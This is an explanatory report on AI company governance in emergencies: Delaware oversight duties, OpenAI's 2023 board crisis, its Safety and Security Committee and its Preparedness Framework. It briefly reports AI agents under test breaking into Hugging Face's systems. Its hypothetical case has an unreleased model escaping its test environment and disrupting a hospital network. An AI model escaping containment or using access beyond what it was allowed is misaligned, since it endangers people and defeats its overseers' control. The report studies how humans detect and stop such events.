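# How AI companies' boards, executives and government contacts are meant to respond to imminent catastrophic harm

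## Who is supposed to be told, and who can stop things

An AI model can do damage during training, testing or public use, including before anyone outside the company that made it knows it exists. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. When staff find that a system may be about to cause grave harm, someone has to stop it, someone has to tell the company's leaders, and someone may have to tell a government. The main developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and handling catastrophic risks from their models. Lawmakers in California and elsewhere have added reporting duties with deadlines.

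Ordinary company law determines who may give orders to whom in an AI company. OpenAI and Anthropic both run their businesses as Delaware corporations, so Delaware's statutes and court rulings matter most.

### Who runs a company

Management is the chief executive and the other officers who run the company day to day. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, the company's bylaws or its board set their titles and duties. They work there full time, manage the people who hold the passwords, and can have a model switched off within minutes.

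The board of directors sits above them and is legally responsible for managing the company or directing those who do. In practice, most directors have other jobs, meet on a fixed schedule (often once a quarter) and leave daily decisions to management. Their strongest power is to appoint and dismiss the chief executive. In 2026, in *DSM Holdco, Inc. v. Demoulas*, a Delaware judge upheld three directors' decision to suspend and later dismiss a chief executive who had long resisted board oversight. The chief executive proved that he ran the business well but lost because directors may consider more than how well the business is doing.

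A board can act before its next quarterly meeting. The law firm DLA Piper notes that Delaware's corporation statute sets no notice period for calling a board meeting, although a company's own bylaws may. Directors can meet by telephone. Unless the company's rules provide otherwise, a majority of the directors makes a quorum (the minimum number who must attend), and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, four directors on a call are enough, and three of them can carry a vote. Directors can also approve a decision without meeting, by written consent. DLA Piper describes this as a quicker route for urgent business, but it may well be slower in the middle of the night, because every director has to consent and one who can't be reached can hold up the decision.

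A board committee is a smaller group of directors that does part of the board's work. The best-known example in the AI industry is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent. A board can give a committee nearly all of its own powers, with a few exceptions such as changing the bylaws. A committee of three needs only two members on the phone, which makes it more practical than the full board in an emergency. But it has only the powers the board gave it, so a committee whose mandate is to review safety reports cannot order anyone to do anything, whatever its name.

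A nonprofit parent is an organisation without shareholders that controls a for-profit company, usually through its votes as a shareholder. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit parent of OpenAI's business. Under the Delaware Code, holders of a majority of the votes can generally remove directors with or without cause, though staggered terms and special classes of shares can limit this. To use this power, the parent's board has to meet, replace the company's directors and wait for the new directors to instruct management. This takes days or weeks unless the same people sit on both boards or the parent has negotiated a more direct right.

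OpenAI's and Anthropic's businesses are also public benefit corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, directors of these for-profit companies must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. Directors of a conventional Delaware company may consider other people's interests only so far as doing so also benefits shareholders financially, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

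This changes what directors may do more than what they must do. A director who gives up revenue to protect strangers is well protected legally. So is one who puts revenue first, provided that the decision is informed, free of personal interest and not so unreasonable that no sensible person would approve it. The people affected cannot sue the directors under the balancing duty. Only shareholders can, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, first ruled on these duties on 29 July 2026, in a dispute about financing. The lawyers Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude that boards which inform themselves and have no conflict of interest should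 have broad protection.

### The test case

Suppose that at 02:00 on a Saturday, an on-call engineer at an AI company sees an alert that an unreleased model has left its test environment and is disrupting a hospital network. People may be hurt within hours. The chief executive is asleep, the directors live in several time zones, and the next scheduled board meeting is weeks away. The hospital's staff know that their systems are failing but don't know why.

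The case is invented. It is useful because it forces a company's rules to produce names and telephone numbers, and it splits the response into four questions:

1. Who detects the danger? Somebody has to be watching at that hour, and has to recognise the alert as an emergency rather than a fault to look at on Monday.
2. Who has stop authority, meaning the power to halt a training run, a test or a deployed model? The engineer may have it, or may need a manager's approval first.
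3. Whom inside the company must they tell? Passing a warning up to someone with more authority is escalation, and it can end with a team leader, the chief executive or the board.
4. Whom outside the company must they tell? Telling a government or an affected party is notification. Telling the public is disclosure, which usually comes later and serves other purposes.

A company can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. If the engineer can halt the model alone but has no instructions about contacting the hospital, the attack may end at 02:10 while doctors still don't know what caused it or whether it will resume. The hospital needs that information to decide whether to switch to paper records or send ambulances elsewhere. Stopping the model also may not repair the network. Each approval the engineer must seek adds delay, which can be long if someone doesn't answer the phone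 at that hour.

It also matters whether a rule requires someone to act, allows them to, or leaves the question open. A company whose safety team "must inform the board within an hour" is very different from one whose safety team "may inform the board", though the two would look much the same until there was an emergency.

### What a board must be able to find out

Directors of Delaware companies have a duty of oversight, which requires them to make a genuine attempt to learn about serious problems inside the company. Shareholders enforce it by suing on the company's behalf to recover its losses. Patients at the hospital in the test case could not enforce the duty, though they might have other claims against the company.

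The duty took its modern form in a case about Caremark, a health care company that prosecutors had charged with paying physicians to refer patients. The affair cost the company about $250 million. In *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, Chancellor Allen (1996) had to decide whether to approve the shareholders' settlement with the directors. A 1963 ruling had held that directors need not look for wrongdoing they have no reason to suspect, but Allen refused to read it as permission to remain uninformed. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system that can bring timely and accurate information to management and the board.

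Allen then made liability very hard to establish. Directors who did not know of the wrongdoing would be liable only if a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight showed that they lacked good faith. He thought a demanding test was probably good for shareholders, since capable people would otherwise refuse to serve on boards. The Caremark directors had a compliance committee, outside auditors and an ethics manual, and he considered the claims against them extremely weak.

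Twenty-three years later, in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholders' suit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries over their alleged failure to monitor food safety. The company made little besides ice cream. Its plants had repeatedly tested positive for listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in 2013 and 2014, and management knew. In 2015 three people died. Chief Justice Strine (2019) held that the shareholders had plausibly alleged that the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time set aside to discuss it and no rule requiring management to give the board safety reports. The directors replied that the company had safety manuals, that regulators inspected its plants and that managers briefed them on operations. Strine rejected this argument because managers discuss operations at any company's board meetings, and following some of a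 regulator's rules does not mean that the board itself is monitoring the danger.

Blue Bell's board met on 19 February 2015, after state health officials had reported listeria in the company's products, but did not discuss the listeria. The company began a limited recall four days later. Strine observed in the opinion that the directors then left the response to management instead of holding more frequent emergency meetings. The company did not recall all its products until 20 April.

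The gaps were even longer at Boeing. A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Vice Chancellor Zurn (2021) described what followed in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, drawing on the shareholders' complaint and the documents behind it. The chief executive first wrote to the board about the crash on 5 November. In a half-page email, he told the directors that the fleet was safe and did not mention the flight-control software that investigators later identified as the cause. The directors first convened on 23 November, on a call that the invitation described as optional. They first addressed the crash at a formal meeting in mid-December, seven weeks after it happened, when they spent five minutes on a legal memo that covered it among other things. A second 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. According to Zurn, the board did not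 deliberate on grounding the aircraft until after the US aviation regulator had grounded it.

Boeing had an internal body that received safety complaints, but it did not report to the board. Zurn found that the shareholders had adequately alleged both grounds for liability: that the directors never set up a reporting system for airplane safety, and that they ignored a glaring warning. The directors later agreed to settle for $237.5 million, according to the legal news site JD Supra, and the claims never went to trial. *Boeing* (2021), an analysis on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, places the ruling in a series of recent Delaware cases that exposed outside directors to possible personal liability after product-safety disasters.

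An AI company's board would therefore be wise to have a committee or regular agenda item on catastrophic risk, a rule requiring management to report on it, and a way for staff warnings to reach directors. None of these has to work especially well, because courts ask whether the board tried. Strine lists suits that failed even though the harm was severe, including one against General Motors' directors after customers had died. The shareholders in that case had conceded that a reporting system existed and complained only that it should have been better.

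None of the three rulings sets a deadline in hours for informing the board. Allen wrote of information reaching the board in a timely manner "as a matter of ordinary operations". A company that sends its directors a thorough safety report every quarter might satisfy the duty of oversight and still have nobody for the engineer in the test case to call on Saturday. Any duty to report within hours has to come from the company's own rules or from the newer AI laws.

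### Stopping, and deciding what happens next

A board that meets quarterly is better suited to checking management than to handling emergencies. Directors do not watch the monitoring systems, and most could not interpret an alert. They learn about a crisis mainly from the executives whose conduct they are supposed to judge. But they can decide in advance who has stop authority, test whether the telephone numbers work, and remove a chief executive who overrides the safety staff. Allen described a similar division of labour, writing that the law requires a board to authorise only the most significant acts, such as mergers, fundamental changes in the business and the appointment of the chief executive.

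There is a serious argument for involving the board sooner, because some emergency decisions are among the most significant a company will make, such as whether to withdraw its main product for months or keep running a system that its own staff believe could kill people. Executives also have reasons to play a danger down. In November 2018, when the regulator ordered changes to the 737 MAX flight manual, Boeing's chief executive warned a colleague to take care that the manual did not restrict near-term deliveries. A board that hears only from such a chief executive is badly placed, though still better off than one that hears nothing. *OpenAI escapes the sandbox* (2026), published in the trade publication Governance Intelligence after the Hugging Face breach, argued that questions such as who authorises safeguards were becoming matters for boards as well as technical teams. This is commentary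 rather than evidence, but the position is reasonable, and a board can take up such questions at an ordinary meeting.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because stopping a model and restarting it are different decisions. In the test case, nobody outside the company uses the model, so stopping it by mistake would only waste some computing time and cause some embarrassment. Waiting when the danger is real could lead to deaths, so the engineer should be able to stop the model alone and explain afterwards. The decision to restart it, or to continue despite a warning, can wait for people with more authority.

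Deciding whether to switch off a released model is harder. If other hospitals depend on it, switching it off at 02:00 could also hurt patients, and the engineer would have to choose between two dangers while knowing very little about either. A company would want a senior executive on the phone within minutes, and a director soon after.

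## OpenAI's board in 2022 and 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board used the strongest power a board has and dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors said they acted because he had not been honest with them. No model was causing harm at the time. Within five days Altman had his job back, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him were leaving.

*因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), from the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志, draws on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI to describe the structure behind that power. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company with capped returns to raise money for research, but the nonprofit's board kept control, and the mission of benefiting humanity took priority over investors' profits. Neither Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, nor the staff could vote the nonprofit's directors out.

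In November 2023 the board had six members. Three of them worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman, who was the board's chair and the company's president, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The outsiders depended on the insiders for most of what they knew about the company, and they needed one insider's vote to have a majority.

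### What the directors did not know

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner said on the podcast The TED AI Show in May 2024 that the board was not told in advance and learned of the launch on Twitter. She said Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had sometimes lied to it outright, and she gave the launch as one example. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked about her account.

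Altman may have had an innocent reason for not mentioning the launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI released it as a free research preview and few people expected its success, so he may not have thought it important enough. But that would mean that management alone was deciding which launches the directors needed to hear about, and it misjudged the one that changed the company. Toner gave the episode a different emphasis in an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, where she took it as a sign of how quickly AI companies make decisions under competitive pressure. A company in a hurry can leave its board uninformed without anyone intending to deceive it, although Toner plainly believes that Altman intended to.

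OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, that reviewed releases of OpenAI's models. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that this committee had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

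The same article reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and that Altman did not tell the directors. The directors had allegedly received a false answer about the three enhancements, but they received no information about the Indian test, so they had no reason to ask about it. Both accounts are secondhand, and neither establishes that Altman meant to mislead anyone. He might, for example, have misunderstood what the committee had approved, or heard about the Indian test late himself.

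If the claims are accurate, though, OpenAI's directors couldn't tell whether the company's safety check was working, because they relied on the chief executive to tell them what the joint committee had decided. If the committee had sent its decisions straight to the directors, they would have seen the discrepancy over the enhancements without having to judge Altman's honesty. They might still not have learned about the Indian test, because the committee would have had no decision to send if Microsoft had bypassed it. Someone who knew about the test would have had to tell the directors.

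Some of the directors' concerns were about money. They were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, as *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* also reports. Altman said he did not benefit from it. Hao writes that after OpenAI agreed its 2019 deal with Microsoft, some members of Dario Amodei's research team thought Microsoft had received more access to the company's technology than Altman had told them. Amodei later left and co-founded Anthropic.

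Information from senior staff finally led the board to act. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, told directors of her doubts about Altman's leadership, and she, Toner and Sutskever began to document his conduct. Sutskever assembled seventy pages of internal Slack messages to show why Altman and Brockman should not be running OpenAI. He sent them as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman. *OpenAI #16*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, gives this detail.

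The warnings eventually reached the directors, but they came from the chief technology officer and the chief scientist, who sat on the board himself and still felt he had to hide what he was doing. A junior engineer with the same concerns would have had a much harder time raising them with the board.

### From dismissal to return

On Thursday 16 November, the board voted to dismiss Altman and make Murati interim chief executive. Sutskever and the three outside directors supported the decision, making up four of the six board members. Brockman, who chaired the board, did not know about it.

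The directors told almost nobody in advance that they planned to fire Sam Altman. Toner later explained that she believed he would do everything he could to undermine the board if he suspected their plan (Lawler, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member explains why they fired Sam Altman*).

On Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video meeting at noon from a hotel in Las Vegas, where he had gone for a Formula 1 race. Sutskever told him that he was fired and that an announcement would follow shortly. Altman asked how he could help, according to Hao's book.

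OpenAI announced that the board had concluded after a review that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the directors in exercising their responsibilities. The directors gave no examples. They praised Murati at greater length and said they expected a seamless transition.

The board had announced that Brockman would give up the chair but stay on as president, but he resigned the same day, Fortune (2023) reported. Three senior researchers also left, according to a report by The Information cited by SiliconANGLE (2023). They included Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, and Aleksander Madry, who led the team that evaluated potential risks from AI. Madry's departure meant that, within hours of acting, the board had lost one of the people it would most need in an emergency.

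On Saturday 18 November, staff and investors wanted to know what Altman had done. Employees learned from an internal memo only that the board had not acted in response to malfeasance. This ruled out the gravest suspicions but also made the dismissal look less justified. Meanwhile, Altman was at home in San Francisco organising what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". Farrow and Marantz write that his phone records show him on calls for more than twelve hours a day.

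On a call after the dismissal, the directors pressed Altman to acknowledge a pattern of deception. People on the call told The New Yorker that he answered, "I can't change my personality." Altman does not recall saying this but does not deny it.

On Sunday 19 November, 48 hours after announcing Altman's removal, the directors still stood by their decision. They replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the second interim chief executive in three days. After asking why the board had removed Altman, Shear wrote publicly that it was not over any specific disagreement about safety, according to the WIRED article *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. He did not make the reason public.

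On Monday 20 November, Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had publicly backed Altman. Later that day, OpenAI's employees signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and that Altman return. Good Morning America reported that nearly all of the company's 800 employees signed; according to other accounts, about 700 threatened to leave. Murati, who had brought her concerns about Altman to the board, was the first to sign, and the signatories also included Sutskever, who had told Altman he was fired.

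The number of employees who signed the letter is an uncertain guide to what they thought of Altman. *OpenAI Helen Toner speaks*, a commentary on Toner's podcast interview, discusses the pressure on staff to sign. Employees also had reason to fear for the company's survival, whatever they thought of him, and they could leave for Microsoft, which was hiring.

Toner came under pressure too. She told an interviewer that a company lawyer had urged her to resign and argued that the directors could be in breach of their fiduciary duty, their legal duty to act in the organisation's interests. She considered this an attempt at intimidation, according to *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023). The lawyer's argument was weaker than it might sound, because the directors of a nonprofit owe their duty to its mission, and protecting that mission could sometimes seriously harm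 the business.

The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday 21 November, and Altman was chief executive again by Wednesday morning. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair of a new initial board with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to stay. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Altman did not immediately get his seat back. The new board agreed to commission a review of what had happened.

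### What the law firm concluded

Taylor and Summers oversaw the review. They interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale, as OpenAI (2023) announced in December. WilmerHale's lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors, and examined more than 30,000 documents. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI announced that the review was complete, that the board had full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and that Altman would rejoin the board.

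WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to his dismissal. In its view, the directors acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. It also found that they acted quickly, without warning the company's main stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith and had not anticipated some of the instability that followed. He added that the directors' concerns were not about product safety or security, the company's finances, or its statements to customers and business partners.

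On safety, this agrees with what Shear wrote in 2023 and with what Toner said that December, when she described the issue as one of trust. It is also compatible with the claims about GPT-4, which concern safety approvals. Directors can object to receiving false information about a safety check, and conclude that they can no longer supervise the person releasing the product, without believing that the product is dangerous.

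The review is hard to assess from outside because OpenAI published only a summary. The summary does not settle what Altman told his directors about GPT-4, including whether he misdescribed the joint committee's approvals or concealed the Indian test. The directors who released it had also taken over from the people under review, and the company had already reinstated Altman. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and several of them favour the old board.

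### Could another board have succeeded?

Many people concluded from that week that a nonprofit board cannot overrule a company whose staff and investors oppose it. One person quoted in the WIRED article said that if OpenAI's board had been powerless all along, exposing this was probably a good thing. The evidence for this view is strong. The directors had the legal right to hold out, and no one could have removed them, but they could not force employees to stay or Microsoft to keep supporting the company. If they had refused to give in, they might have been left governing an organisation with very few employees.

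The opposing view is that these particular directors handled the dismissal badly. They accused Altman of a lack of candour but gave staff no examples. They appointed an interim chief executive who joined the revolt within three days, and they had evidently not secured Microsoft's support. A contributor to *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, a forum discussion at the time, complained that the board seemed unable to think even two steps ahead. That is a little harsh, but WilmerHale's findings about the rushed timetable and the lack of warning lend it some support.

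Toner answers that preparing allies would have given Altman time to stop the dismissal. This is plausible, since he organised an effective resistance within hours even without warning, but it explains less convincingly what happened after Friday, when the dismissal was public. The directors could have published a short list of specific incidents. This might have exposed Murati and others who had confided in them, a real drawback, but Murati was then running the company and they could have asked her. They could also have suspended Altman while they investigated, as the directors in the Demoulas case did with their chief executive. A suspension would have let them hear his side and been easier to defend to employees than an immediate, unexplained dismissal.

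A fuller explanation probably would not have been enough by itself. It might have persuaded some employees to wait, and a few hundred fewer signatures would have made the threat to leave less frightening. But Microsoft would still have had $13 billion at stake and strong reasons to offer Altman a job. The board's mistakes made its defeat quicker and more complete, so it is unclear whether a better-prepared board would have won. The episode therefore doesn't establish that nonprofit boards are powerless, but it does show that a board needs to have a successor whom the staff will follow before it announces a chief executive's dismissal.

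Ordinary listed companies face the same difficulty as nonprofits. Jensen Huang left as chief executive of Nvidia in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *AI Industry ‘will be fine’ after Jensen Huang’s ouster from Nvidia* (2026) reports that within about a week, two investment firms and Elon Musk were urging its board to reconsider. A chief executive whom investors consider irreplaceable has some power over any board. Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026) reports that Altman, in a podcast interview that month, said his own support was not about him in particular and that he had brought together people who believed in the same mission. The old directors would have said they were defending that mission too.

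Dismissing the chief executive would also have been a poor way to respond to an emergency. OpenAI changed chief executives three times between Friday and Wednesday. If the engineer in the test case had needed permission to shut down a model that Saturday, it would have been hard to tell whose permission counted. Directors who distrust a chief executive's handling of a dangerous model need a narrower power that they can use without first winning a dispute over who runs the company, such as the power to order staff to halt that model.

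In a November 2026 interview on The Verge's podcast Decoder, Toner said that of course she would vote the same way again, and that the directors had known it would be painful. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reports that she also said the world is in a bad position if its hopes depend on one person being trustworthy. She wants structures that involve more people with a wider range of perspectives. She and McCauley had gone further in The Economist in May 2024, arguing that OpenAI's experiment in self-governance was not enough without regulation, as Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) recounts. In the SRF interview, Toner said companies should have to disclose the risks they see and how they make decisions, and should let independent auditors check whether they are doing what they claim.

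## OpenAI's nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's directors can now order the company to hold back a model without dismissing its chief executive. This power belongs to the nonprofit parent's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which OpenAI announced in May 2024, six months after Altman's return. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's powers a condition of letting the company restructure.

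### What the Foundation controls

The restructuring turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, which the OpenAI Foundation still controls (Fortune, 2025). The Foundation owns only around a quarter of the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025), so its control depends on a special class of shares, Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and can remove them, as long as the Foundation holds those shares. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or give other shares a vote on directors.

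The boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the company consist of almost the same people. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and campaigners critical of the restructuring, found that Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, was the only Foundation director without a seat on the company's board. OpenAI appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards in July 2026.

This overlap would save time in an emergency, because the same directors could act for the Foundation and the company on a single call. But it makes the Foundation a weak check on the company's board, because directors who overruled the company would mostly be overruling their own decisions. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general that by late October 2026 at least one director besides Kolter would serve only on the Foundation's board. In September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano announced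 that he was joining the Foundation's board. If he stays off the company's board, his appointment fulfils that commitment.

### How the committee got its powers

OpenAI set up the SSC after disbanding its Superalignment team, which had worked on controlling AI's existential dangers, Quartz reported. The committee spent 90 days reviewing the company's safety processes and recommended independent governance for safety and security, which OpenAI adopted in September 2024. Altman, who had been a member, left the committee. Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it, with Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the former Sony executive Nicole Seligman as members.

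OpenAI gave the Safety and Security Committee, along with the full board, "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". Peters pointed out in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* that all the committee's members were also OpenAI directors, so it was unclear how independent they were.

The attorneys general then secured further conditions. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Under her conditions, published in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the SSC can "require mitigation measures", up to and including halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee therefore does not have to prove that the company has broken a rule before it intervenes.

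California's agreement adds "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, which the Foundation and the company were to set out in a contract. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not published the contract's wording or explained how it interprets "safety and security".

The agreements expressly mention halting a release, but a model can be dangerous long before release. The SSC could argue that stopping a test is also a mitigation measure, and its oversight does extend to model "development". A manager could reply that the committee can order nothing beyond halting a release. The unpublished contract may settle the point, but if it doesn't, the test could continue while the two sides argue.

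The SSC has used its authority over releases. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay" on two occasions. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. Little is public about when or why these delays happened. The testimony is good evidence that the SSC can delay a planned launch when it has time to examine it, which is easier than stopping a model already causing harm.

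### Safety and profit

Directors of a public benefit corporation usually have to balance competing interests, but OpenAI's agreements remove that duty for safety and security issues. On these issues, OpenAI's directors must consider "only the Mission", which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests. In the test case, a director could not argue that the company should wait because news of a shutdown might hurt the share price.

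The rule is strict, but it is a weaker safeguard than it looks. A director can sincerely believe that humanity benefits if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful competitors, and that staying ahead takes money, so the director can treat a financial reason as part of the mission. The rule also applies to directors, while executives make most of the decisions about individual models, and California's agreement contains no matching rule for executives.

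### What OpenAI must tell the attorneys general

OpenAI's duties to notify the attorneys general cover corporate changes. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in its own Class N rights. It must also give advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority. Delaware's attorney general is entitled to advance notice of significant governance changes.

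Neither state's terms include a duty to report a dangerous incident. Senior company managers must be available to meet California's officials quarterly, "and more frequently as needed", and OpenAI must work with them beforehand to provide timely information about its operations. An incident could well come up at such a meeting, but weeks after it happened. Under the agreement's filing rules, a formal notice that arrives at the weekend counts as filed on the next business day, which is sensible for a proposed merger but no use in an emergency. Any duty to warn a government quickly has to come from other laws.

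### How a risk decision is made

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out who in the company decides whether a model is safe enough. It covers risks of "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

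OpenAI sets two thresholds for each category of risk it tracks. A model at the High level could significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

Before deployment, staff test the model and compile a report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The SAG judges how capable the model is and how much risk would remain after safeguards, then recommends what to do next. It can ask for deeper research or recommend different deployment conditions. It sends its recommendations to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or their designee, who makes the final decision. The SSC oversees the process.

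| Step | Who acts | OpenAI's verb | Duty or option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the evidence and recommend next steps | SAG | "is responsible for" | Duty |
| Decide whether to deploy and accept any remaining risk | Chief executive or designate | "is responsible for" | Duty, but the decision can go against the SAG's advice |
| Decide without the SAG | Chief executive or designate | "can also make decisions" | Option |
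| Let the SSC see the processes | Not specified | "will be given visibility" | Duty, without a deadline |
| Review a decision or demand information | SSC | "can review", "require" | Option |
| Reverse a decision | Full board | "may reverse" | Option |
| Ask the SAG to handle a report urgently | "We" | "can request" | Option |
| Arrange an immediate reaction with management | SAG chair | "should also coordinate" | Expectation |

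OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) assesses the risk and must advise on it. The chief executive or a designate appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The SAG cannot block a decision, and OpenAI specifies that it cannot "filibuster" either. This lets the company act quickly in an emergency without waiting for the group's report, but it also means that only the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) or the board can stop a chief executive who is determined to release a model.

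Those directors may hear about the disagreement later than they once would have. When OpenAI (2023) introduced the first version of the framework, it said the SAG would send its reports "concurrently to Leadership and the Board of Directors" (quoted in ETV Bharat). The 2025 version has no such sentence. The SSC receives "visibility into processes" and can ask for more, but the directors have to know about an issue before they can ask about it.

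The framework's last paragraph on decision-making covers urgent cases. If a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, OpenAI "can request a fast track" for the SAG to process a report, and the SAG chair "should also coordinate with OpenAI Leadership for immediate reaction as needed". OpenAI does not say who may make the request or how quickly anyone must respond, and the paragraph doesn't mention the SSC or the board. In the same version of the framework, OpenAI announced that it was giving safety drills a lower priority, in favour of continuously testing its safeguards against attack. Both are useful, but testing safeguards won't show whether the SAG chair can be reached at a weekend.

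### The promised rewrite

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework with stricter safeguards, including regular monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, as saying that staff could not proceed with a workload until it met the new requirements.

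As of mid-November 2026, OpenAI does not seem to have published a rewritten version of the framework. Not For Private Gain found in September that the April 2025 version was still current. None of the nine posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page dated between 7 October and 9 November announces a new framework, though OpenAI could have published a revision less prominently. The April 2025 version is out of date because it predates the restructuring and describes the SSC as a committee of a single OpenAI board. It also gives the full board the power to reverse decisions but does not mention the SSC's own power to halt a release.

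The delay matters most for models at the Critical level. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but the framework contains no such standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It has since classed its model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. The company paused some training and testing, introduced measures such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Not For Private Gain calls these measures improvised. OpenAI could answer that it did specify safeguards in a different document, and the framework's wording allows that reading. But an emergency standard loses much of its benefit if the company writes it during the emergency.

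OpenAI has published two other accounts of its process. One, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain regards it as a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework that matters more legally, because OpenAI faces penalties under Californian law for breaking it. OpenAI had said when it published the document that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

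OpenAI's more recent account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, requires a safety review before a model can advance to the next stage. Determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, which makes that step optional, and are "overseen by" the SSC. In the Preparedness Framework, by contrast, the SAG is responsible for reviewing every deployment within its scope. The newer wording might only mean that safety staff settle minor questions themselves during research. If OpenAI intends it to cover major decisions too, the SAG's review has become optional for those as well.

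### The hospital emergency under OpenAI's rules

For models at the High level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires on-call staff to monitor security logs around the clock and respond to incidents. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also maintains an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, with procedures for judging an incident's severity and "notifying appropriate internal teams".

It is less clear whether the engineer can stop the model. OpenAI has response teams that "if necessary, take action to mitigate and contain incidents", which suggests that a team can act without waiting for the chief executive. But the company's description of the plan doesn't identify who may give the order. The Preparedness Framework deals mainly with decisions to deploy a model and assigns all final decisions to the chief executive or a designate, so an engineer who read only that document might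 reasonably conclude that someone had to contact Altman first. In November 2026, after a further incident, OpenAI introduced new tools for stopping AI workloads.

The fast track might not apply, because it is for risks of "severe harm". A failing hospital network could kill dozens of people, far fewer than the thousands in OpenAI's definition. The engineer could make a good argument that a model able to do this to one hospital might do it to hundreds, but making it would take time. The incident response plan is probably the better route because it covers a wider range of incidents.

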